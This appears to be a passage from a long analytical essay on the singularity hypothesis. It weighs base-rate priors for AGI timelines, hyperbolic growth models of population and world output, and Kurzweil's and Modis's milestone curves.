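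Karnofsky accepted the correction but not the conclusion. He said the growth models he relied on already allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, so the critic needed a more specific, quantitative argument. He agreed that the trends mattered, and said he would have written the series very differently if insights per person had held steady. He thought the broad trends made an explosion plausible without strongly implying it, and the evidence about AI took him above 50%. Moving from 5% or 10% to even odds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 or 9, respectively, which is a real burden but far from an extraordinary one. Karnofsky's forecast therefore depends mainly on a prospect argument, and a critic who discusses only economic growth has not answered it.

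### Counting the years of failure

Another way to find a starting probability is to consider how long people have tried to build human-level AI without success. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases, which he applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and that we at first consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then after *n* trials without the event, the probability that it will happen in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2).

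*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Epoch AI, 2022) applies the rule to AI. The field is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By 2021 there had been 65 years of failure, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/67, or about 1.5%. The chance of another failure was 66/67, and the year after that it would be 67/68, because there would be one more failure to count. The fractions for the next 15 years multiply to 66/81, or about 81.5%, so the chance of success by 2036 was about 18.5%.

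The calculation comes from Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, where 64 failures and 16 remaining years give about 20%. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He thought Laplace's rule was far too optimistic about AGI, because it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building it in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the length of each trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

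Davidson solved this by choosing the probability for the first year separately. If this is 1/*N*, under his usual assumptions the probability for the next year, after *n* years without AGI, is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule amounts to setting *N* at 2. After comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, Davidson preferred an *N* of about 300, and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. With an *N* of 300, after 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/364 instead of 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%.

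Davidson's final estimate was higher than 4% because calendar years may be a poor measure of effort. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown quickly, so the next 15 years might contain a large share of all the effort ever made. When he counted each 1% increase in total research time as a trial, he got 8% by 2036. When he counted each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest AI project, he got 15%. He gave each of the three methods 30% weight and kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that AGI will never be built. The weighted average of 4%, 8%, 15% and 0% is about 8%, the same as the result of his fuller calculation.

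The table compares these 2021 estimates with Karnofsky's. The last column shows how strong further evidence would have to be, as a likelihood ratio, to move someone from Davidson's central estimate to Karnofsky's.

| By the year | Laplace's rule, 64 failures | Davidson, central | Davidson, low to high | Karnofsky | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 20% | 8% | 1% to 18% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
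| 2060 | 38% | 13% | 3% to 25% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 55% | 20% | 5% to 35% | about 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky concludes that the burden on anyone with detailed evidence about AI is not enormous, and the likelihood ratios support this. Even starting from Davidson's low figure of a 5% chance of AGI by 2100, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 38 would raise the probability to two thirds. The comparison is slightly unfair to Karnofsky, because AI might transform the world without meeting Davidson's definition of AGI.

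The method also shows how little one can infer from past failure. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of AGI per year would have lowered it only to 1/364 after 64 years without success. According to Davidson, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief they could have held in 1956, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. They may have good reasons for that belief, but decades of failed attempts are not one of them.

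A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the whole approach because they thought it made no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to draw conclusions about all later trials from its probability. The commenter is right that the model is unrealistic, since nobody in 1956 made an attempt that might have produced AGI by luck. Davidson tested whether this matters by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. This second model gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of 2 of each other, because nobody knows how many steps are left.

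A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of the work, pointed out that the same starting probability should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. Davidson had already used this idea to check his estimate. He supposed that researchers in 2020 were working on ten technologies that could transform the world, and that fewer than one in twenty would arrive in the next ten years. On that assumption, AGI's first-year probability should be below 1/100. A stricter version put the limit at 1/300, which is also his central estimate. He put little trust in these precise numbers, and he describes the arguments in all his comparisons as fairly weak.

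Epoch AI's 2022 explanation kept Davidson's estimates and read off figures for other dates, including about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. Counting 2021 to 2025 as five more failures lowers the simplest version's chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/369. Updating the versions based on researchers and computing power would require new data, because Davidson had to forecast how fast both would grow. He also warned that his figures for the near future were too high, because his method ignored that the AI of 2021 was nowhere near AGI. Anyone who uses his figures now has to ask whether that warning still holds. Davidson has since turned to more direct evidence. He co-wrote *Rebooting the singularity*, half of which is about the actual rate of progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when it would accelerate.

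### Three probabilities multiplied together

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from around 2011, asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend. He divided Vinge's scenario into three events. *A* is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. *B* is that these computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far more intelligent than people. *C* is that this transforms the world enormously and begins what Vinge called the post-human era. As Nielsen defines them, *C* can happen only if *B* does, and *B* only if *A* does, so

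probability of *C* = probability of *A* × probability of *B* given *A* × probability of *C* given *B*.

Nielsen thinks a reasonable person should put *A* between 10% and 90%. Putting it at 1% would require knowing something deep about how human thought works and why computers cannot match it, and he doesn't believe anyone knows that. Putting it at 99% would require being sure that there is no unknown obstacle and that civilization will not suffer a major setback. He points out that people are usually too confident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

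He gives *B* the same range, and *C* a range of 20% to 90%. Multiplying the three lowest figures together, and then the three highest, gives a range of 0.2% to just over 70%, and he considers both ends extreme. For people with moderate views, he suggests 20% to 80% for *A* and *B* and 30% to 80% for *C*, which gives roughly 1% to 50%. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the Singularity needs a deep and careful argument for why it won't happen.

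One reader asked whether this would let people assign sizable probabilities to any nonsense they knew little about, such as a teacup in the sky. The example goes back to Bertrand Russell's teapot, which he imagined orbiting the sun where nobody could disprove it. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn could have got there only on one of very few space missions. Engineers control a spacecraft's weight so tightly that they would have noticed the teapot before launch or when the craft adjusted its course. People therefore know enough to give the teapot a tiny probability.

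That deals with the teapot but not with the general worry. Sometimes ignorance makes a low probability reasonable. Someone who knows only that a lottery has a million tickets should give any particular ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and needs no deep insight into why it will lose. A claim starts out with a low probability if it picks out one possibility among very many. Thorstad could say that the claim that intelligence will show sustained, accelerating growth is of this kind, because intelligence could grow in so many other ways. Nielsen assumes that it is not when setting a 10% minimum for *B*. Neither can settle this by pointing out how little anybody knows.

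An anonymous commenter objected instead that the result depends on how many steps one counts. Between the invention of human-level AI and a Singularity, somebody must have the hardware to run the AI, want to run it, be legally allowed to, and let it run for long enough. The commenter listed seven steps and an easier eighth, and argued that a sceptic could defend a low probability for each. The table shows the results if the probability of each step ranges from 10% to 90%.

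| Number of steps | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 48% |

Nielsen replied that dividing an event into smaller steps cannot change its probability. If someone divides *A* into three equally likely steps and still gives *A* a 10% chance, each step must have a chance of about 46%. He also thought the commenter's low figures were absurd because they implied that people could design a working AI and then have a more than 99% chance of never getting it running as intended.

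Nielsen is right about the arithmetic and that nobody should give every small step a 10% chance. But the commenter has found a weakness in how he chose his ranges. He defended the 10% minimum by saying that people should not be overconfident about things they don't understand, and this advice applies equally well whether the argument has one step, three or seven. If he had used only this advice to set the ranges, the lowest reasonable probability could be anything from 10% to 1 in 10 million. We can rule out the longer chain because we know something about the steps, for example that people rarely invent an important technology and then leave it unused. So the range of 0.2% to 70% reflects Nielsen's judgment about three particular steps, and a critic can challenge it by giving reasons to think one of them is less likely.

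His chain also covers only the prospect argument. Another reader mentioned Hanson's economy of copied minds, which does not require event *B*, and Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. Anyone who counts that world as a Singularity would need to add its probability to the result.

### What Thorstad and Karnofsky disagree about

Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence and Karnofsky says that no enormous burden exists, but they are discussing different claims. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he sets aside some weaker economic versions of the hypothesis, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Karnofsky's transformative AI might consist of a huge number of systems no more intelligent than good human researchers. Someone could accept Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100,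 give Thorstad's kind of explosion only a 1 in 20 chance of following, and so put the chance of the explosion at about 3%.

Karnofsky and Thorstad disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do the research. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that people will soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. Thorstad describes much the same break in history, in which machines control human destiny, but he thinks it would take sustained growth over several orders of magnitude, which he finds very implausible. In the discussion under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a reader asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short period of acceleration would produce something like the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break with the past. The reader replied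 that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, whatever happens to the growth rate afterwards.

If the reader is right, a Singularity needs much less growth than Thorstad supposes, and its starting probability should be higher. But a machine slightly more intelligent than people does not automatically control them. An advocate who relies on less growth has to explain how such a machine, or a very large number of them, would gain control.

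Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis defend weaker versions of it. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of an academic talk or paper, considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad is unimpressed by such moves. The notes to *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, mention people who "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged".

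Advocates can reduce their burden of proof by making a weaker claim, but they must then either drop any conclusion that depended on the stronger claim or find another argument for it. For example, someone who defends only a few years of unusually fast AI research cannot assume that it will produce machines able to wipe out humanity at will.

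## The history of population and economic growth

The trend argument is most precise when someone fits a formula to past acceleration and extends it into the future. Several researchers have done this with either world population or gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Some of their formulas closely fit thousands of years of history and reach infinity within this century.

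### A growth law that reaches infinity

Let *y* be population or output, and *t* the time in years. The growth law is

dy/dt = a · y^(1+B).

The left side is the amount *y* gains per year. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the percentage growth rate, a · y^B. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic if *B* is above 0. Each time *y* doubles, the growth rate doubles if *B* is 1 and rises by about 41% if *B* is 0.5.

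To find out when *y* becomes infinite, it helps to follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as *y* grows and reaches zero when *y* is infinite. Its rate of change is −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt. Putting the growth law in place of dy/dt leaves −aB, which is constant, so y^(−B) falls in a straight line. If today's value of *y* is y₀, the line reaches zero after

y₀^(−B) ÷ (aB) = 1 ÷ (B × a · y₀^B) = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate).

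With growth of 2% a year and a *B* of 0.5, the time to infinity is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. With a *B* of 1 it is 50 years, and with a *B* of 0.1 it is 500. Any *B* above zero leads to infinity eventually, but only a fairly large one does so within a lifetime or two.

Almost nobody takes the infinite value literally, but growth would be extraordinary even before it. With a *B* of 0.5, the growth rate passes 20% a year ten years before the value becomes infinite.

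### The forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, applied the law to the world's population in *Doomsday*. They reasoned that a larger population usually grows more slowly because crowded animals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might become better at dealing with nature and grow faster.

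They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted the curve to them by least squares. The best fit had a *B* of about 1.01, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. On this curve, population became infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gave the date as Friday 13 November. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

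Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They did not expect this to happen, and hoped people would have smaller families instead. Their formula also failed when run backwards, putting the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. Even so, in 2026 Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* still presented the date as a prophecy.

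The forecast did well for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was ahead of the forecast. The table compares the formula with real population and with exponential growth of 2% a year from 1960. The real figures for 1970 and 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones come from the United Nations.

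| Year | Formula, billions | 2% a year from 1960, billions | Real population, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 63 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. In 2024, the UN projected that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. At the beginning of October 2026, six weeks before the supposed doomsday, the formula required about 1.5 trillion people.

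Population size stayed close to the formula's predictions until the late 1990s, although the growth rate had begun to fall thirty years earlier. By 1990 the formula implied growth of 2.7% a year, but the population had grown by 1.8% a year over the previous decade. The formula's early accuracy was also weak evidence for it, because assuming steady 2% growth would have predicted the 1990 population slightly better.

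The failure shows that a trend that closely fits two thousand years of data can go badly wrong within a few decades. The margin of five and a half years allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the law would stop holding. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because food or space ran short. A critic who doubted the forecast in 1960 would have been right even without being able to say what would slow population growth, so it is unfair to require every critic of a trend to name the obstacle in advance.

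But the failure doesn't show that output must also stop accelerating. That depends on whether output needs a growing population to keep accelerating, and answering that question requires a theory of why growth accelerated.

### Why growth might feed on itself

Kremer's theory starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology used to lead to more people rather than richer ones. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) examines this assumption by comparing countries with different land. If both assumptions hold, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology.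 The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, which is the growth law with a *B* of 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. When he estimated the exponent *B* from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, which he advised readers to treat with caution.

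Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and the rising sea cut several populations off from each other. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have made more progress by the time Columbus reconnected them. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, and then Tasmania, which lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. On small Flinders Island, the population had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much besides size, but their order matches the prediction of Kremer's theory.

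However, the theory does not predict a Singularity. In Kremer's full model, if population cannot grow fast enough to keep incomes down, people slowly become richer and eventually have fewer children. Population growth therefore speeds up for most of history and then declines, without any shortage or collapse. An advocate who uses Kremer's theory to explain the acceleration also has to address his explanation of how it ends.

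### Sudden jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson used 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC. In his preferred version of the model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. The world economy as a whole was still doubling only about every 15 years at the time, because in his model the change from farming to industry is slow and not yet complete.

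Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His curve fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a hyperbola needs.

In each of Hanson's periods, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If another jump is as large as the earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a jump likely within a century. In the summary of a later version, Hanson is more cautious and writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period with a doubling time of days.

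He also checked what his models would have predicted from the data available in 1900. The simpler one forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the version he prefers forecast 22-fold growth. Output grew 37-fold. The test is useful, but it covers a growth period that had already begun. Forecasting the start of a new one is much harder, and the only evidence for such a forecast is two earlier jumps, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains before there were people.

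### Roodman's model

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, returned to a smooth growth law but added randomness. He modeled economic output rather than population because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His main series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

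He explains the acceleration with a simple example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because people invest part of what they produce in technology, and a larger economy can invest more.

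A formula without chance cannot allow for plagues, wars or lucky discoveries. Roodman used mathematics from the theory of financial markets to model history with random shocks whose effects carry forward. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plotted, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

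In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity avoidable, but the probability of avoiding it in the model is about 1 in 10^69.

The figure of 1 in 10^69 can't be anyone's real probability, because it assumes that the model is correct. Roodman notes that he left out uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being right, and thinks an explosion impossible otherwise, should put the chance of an explosion by 2047 at about 5%. That estimate depends on the 10%, and the 1 in 10^69 has almost no effect on it.

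Roodman's tests also show where the model fails. He fitted it to the data before a given year and checked how well it predicted output in that year. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was too sudden for the model. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. He reads the 2047 result as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

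### Figures for people nobody counted

All these models rely on population figures for periods with few censuses. Historians can use Roman and Chinese censuses, among other sources, for the centuries since 200 BC, but they have only archaeology and anthropology for earlier times. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used figures, jokingly acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

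Kremer replies that random errors would hide the pattern he found rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population in one period, growth from that period to the next looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. He also got similar results from three other sets of figures. Whatever the exact numbers were, Stone Age growth must have been tiny. By his estimate, it was less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, compared with 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

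The first of those increases is too large for errors to explain, but the second is much less secure. It depends on the estimate that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. If there were really 340 million, growth slowed from about 0.044% a year before that date to 0.029% after it, instead of speeding up. A twofold error seems quite possible for the ancient world.

Repeating the analysis with another data set adds little new evidence, because the data sets are largely derived from the same population figures. DeLong (1998) built his history of world output on Kremer's population figures, most of which came from McEvedy and Jones. Hanson then used DeLong's series for everything after 10,000 BC. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of output are little more than estimates of population multiplied by a constant.

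### One acceleration or several

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that history does not establish smooth hyperbolic growth. He thinks the figures from before about 1700 are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up steadily, and that most economic historians see the Industrial Revolution as a change in how the economy worked. Kremer's account leaves out institutions, culture and sources of energy, and Garfinkel doubts that these were minor factors. Radiocarbon dating also suggests that farming produced separate bursts of growth in different regions.

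Fitting a hyperbola to the whole record cannot show that growth accelerated smoothly. Suppose something grows by 0.1% a year for a thousand years and then by 2% a year for two hundred. A hyperbola will fit this much better than a single exponential, and the fitted *B* will be above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once and is not rising now. To show smooth acceleration, an advocate has to find it within the centuries before industry, where the data are worst.

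Garfinkel had concentrated on testing whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which is a *B* of 1. Commenters pointed out that any *B* above 0 leads to infinite output in a finite time, so rejecting a *B* of 1 would not rule out an estimate like Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this. But the date also depends on *B*. At 2% growth, a *B* of 0.1 would lead to infinite output in 500 years, and no ancient census could distinguish it from 0. Advocates of a Singularity this century therefore need a *B* well above 0, though it need not be 1.

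The other reply is that a history of sudden jumps is hardly reassuring. Hanson gets a more extreme forecast from jumps than others get from smooth curves. Garfinkel agrees that if the growth rate has already jumped twice, it is more likely than not to jump again. But the next jump could still be two thousand years away. A smooth growth law gives a date by itself, whereas someone who believes in jumps needs a separate reason to expect the next one soon.

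### Two hundred years or ten thousand

Sceptics can fairly appeal to a historical trend too. Roodman notes that American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Someone who extends that trend expects no Singularity.

Recent world growth also fits badly with acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post whose author is strongly influenced by the long-run trend, lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, with the last ending in 1960. With a *B* of 0.55, the next three should have taken about 14, 9 and 6 years, but they took 15, 20 and more than 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend, although it treats the history as a whole as support for the possibility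 of radical increases.

By the formula for the time to infinity, with a *B* of 0.55, Roodman's date of 2047 requires growth in 2019 of about 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. The model's median prediction for 2020 was about 7%. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of only about 3.7% a year. Starting the same law from that rate would delay infinity until about 2069. Roodman's date is earlier because his model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for recent growth rates. The model therefore implies that decades of slow growth are random deviations that should end immediately.

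Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce it only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If people instead invest in technology as they do in machinery, growth in the models either explodes or decays. Population growth does not seem to explain the steadiness, since in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at about the same rate. He suggests that the last two centuries may be a temporary departure from the longer trend of acceleration.

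There may be no good theory of why growth has been steady for the last two centuries, but it has been. Those centuries seem the better guide to the next few decades, because the figures are far more reliable and come from an economy with laboratories, companies and low birth rates, like the one whose future we are predicting. The ten-thousand-year record is better evidence on whether growth rates can change greatly, and it shows that they can. That is a reason not to be certain that growth will stay near 2% or 3%, but it does not make an explosion the default expectation for this century. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain what will end two hundred years of steady growth.

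### How AI could restore the old link

The usual explanation for the missing acceleration is that families in rich countries began to have fewer children, so growth in output no longer increased the number of possible inventors as it had before. Roodman's model assumes that it still does, which is one reason its forecasts are so high.

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that shows what follows. In Kremer's notation, the amount of new technology each year is *gpA*^φ, where *g* is research productivity per person, *p* is population and *A* is the existing level of technology. The exponent φ says how much existing technology helps people to find more. If φ is below 1, technology can grow at a steady rate only while population grows too:

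growth of technology = growth of population ÷ (1 − φ).

Suppose φ is 0.5. Population growth of 1% a year then supports 2% growth in technology, and 0.5% supports 1%. If population stops growing, the growth of technology eventually falls towards zero. On this theory the demographic transition, which ended the acceleration, will eventually end steady growth too, unless something else increases the number of researchers. Countries can increase it for a while by moving more of their workers into research, but the share of workers in research cannot rise forever.

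*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of von Foerster's singularity, and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, so a company cannot quickly produce a million more. If AI systems could do the same work, a company could add researchers by buying more computers. More output would pay for more researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. The effective population would then grow with the economy, as the human population did before people began to have smaller families.

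For this to work, AI has to replace researchers, not merely assist them. If machines did 90% of research tasks but still needed people for the rest, and no other work could make up for those tasks, the number of people would limit the pace of research however many machines there were. The number of AI researchers also has to grow at least as fast as ideas become harder to find. Roodman's equations can produce explosive growth even when ideas are getting harder to find, but only for some parameter values.

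The long history of growth gives some reason to believe that growth would speed up if output could once again produce researchers. Economists have identified this link as the cause of past acceleration, but it weakened in the twentieth century. The main proposal for restoring it is AI, which Roodman calls the most plausible channel for another explosion. The argument therefore depends on a particular technology, which a trend argument is not supposed to do. Past growth gives no reason to believe that anyone will build the AI, so an advocate has to support that part of the argument with evidence about AI.

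### Looking for the explosion in economic data

Davidson examined this conditional claim in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and asked whether it might happen by 2100. He compared three views of the past: that the steady growth of the last 150 years or so will continue, that the acceleration of the last ten thousand years will continue, and that nobody understands growth well enough to rely on either pattern. He found that many standard growth models predict an explosion once machines can replace human workers, although bottlenecks could prevent it. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

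The economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether the data already showed the start of an explosion in growth. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, computing should make up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth should speed up. If it can't, computing becomes less important as it gets cheaper, because people spend more and more of their money on things that computers cannot provide. Nordhaus tested these predictions by checking, for example, whether productivity growth and capital's share of income were rising. Most of the results were negative. The trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that it would take roughly a century to arrive, and he concluded that it was not near.

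Nordhaus's data come from before AI systems could do much research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if they could. But both sides can still use his tests. If AI has begun to replace labour on a large scale, an advocate should be able to show productivity growth rising year after year. A critic who finds that it hasn't risen can say that the explosion has not started. However, as von Foerster's forecast shows, a total can look normal for decades after its underlying growth has changed.

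## Lists of milestones and curves of technical progress

Population and output are only indirect evidence about technology, so some writers have counted inventions or measured machines instead. The historian Henry Adams tried something similar. According to Fisher and Severini, he started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, called the pattern a "Law of Acceleration" and extended it to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. People now argue about Kurzweil's version of the argument, which is much more detailed.

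### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil sets out the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It has three steps:

1. The great milestones in the history of life and technology have come closer and closer together.
2. Each technology follows an S-curve, but when it reaches its limit a new one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential or faster.
3. If the curve continues, machines will far exceed the human brain by about the middle of this century. Kurzweil later settled on 2045.

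Kurzweil supports the second step with a small model, in which *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V* because engineers use computers to design computers. Both then grow exponentially. He adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. As evidence, he plots 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

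The model assumes that twice as much computing always produces twice as much new knowledge, however much engineers have already learned. But the research effort needed to keep chips improving has risen many times over. Spending on computers also cannot outgrow the economy forever, because it would eventually use up the whole economy.

Kurzweil also says that the twentieth century contained only about 25 years of overall progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next 25 years would bring a hundred years' worth at that rate. If so, there has been about four times as much technical change since 2001 as in the whole of the twentieth century. That is very hard to believe, because the twentieth century began before the first aeroplane and ended with the Internet. But nobody can strictly refute the claim without a unit of progress, and none exists.

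### How a list can produce acceleration

Kurzweil found his pattern of ever closer milestones in lists from fifteen sources. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, argues that he has confused how people remember history with how it happened. It describes a game from the writer Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most people can easily name someone from the nineteenth century but are struggling by the fifteenth. They run out of names because they know less about earlier centuries, and people listing inventions could run out of examples for the same reason.

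A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that there has been one important invention every year for the last 10,000 years, and that a historian includes an invention from *t* years ago with probability 1/*t*. On average, the list will contain about 2.3 inventions from each of three periods: 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 10 to 100 years ago. The typical gap between entries is then about 3,900 years in the oldest period, 390 in the middle one and 39 in the most recent, so invention appears to accelerate a hundredfold even though its rate was constant.

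The milestones on such a list cluster around the date when the historian is writing. A historian in 1500 with the same habits of memory would have found them clustered around 1500. Kurzweil's chart has roughly this shape, which is why *Machines of Loving Grace* calls it a countdown to the present rather than an exponential trend. The chapter also lists inventions and discoveries that he left out and that don't fit the pattern, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. His biological milestones are mostly steps towards human beings, as if we were the goal of evolution.

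Fifteen sources are not much better than one if all fifteen authors looked back from about the same date. Progress may still have accelerated. Population growth was so slow in the Stone Age that something must have sped up since. But the milestones add little to that evidence and are a poor basis for predicting the date of a Singularity.

### Modis's peak

Modis, the physicist who fits S-curves to Kurzweil's trends, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book and drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and then assumed that all 28 are equally important. This gives

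complexity added = constant ÷ years until the next milestone.

So a milestone followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100.

Modis fitted two curves to the results. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. On the logistic curve, the complexity added by each milestone rises to a peak at about 1990 and then falls. Modis preferred the logistic curve, partly because he thought the exponential forecast absurd and partly because the logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. These percentages measure how well each curve fits the data, not how likely it is to be true, and 30% is too high to rule out the exponential curve.

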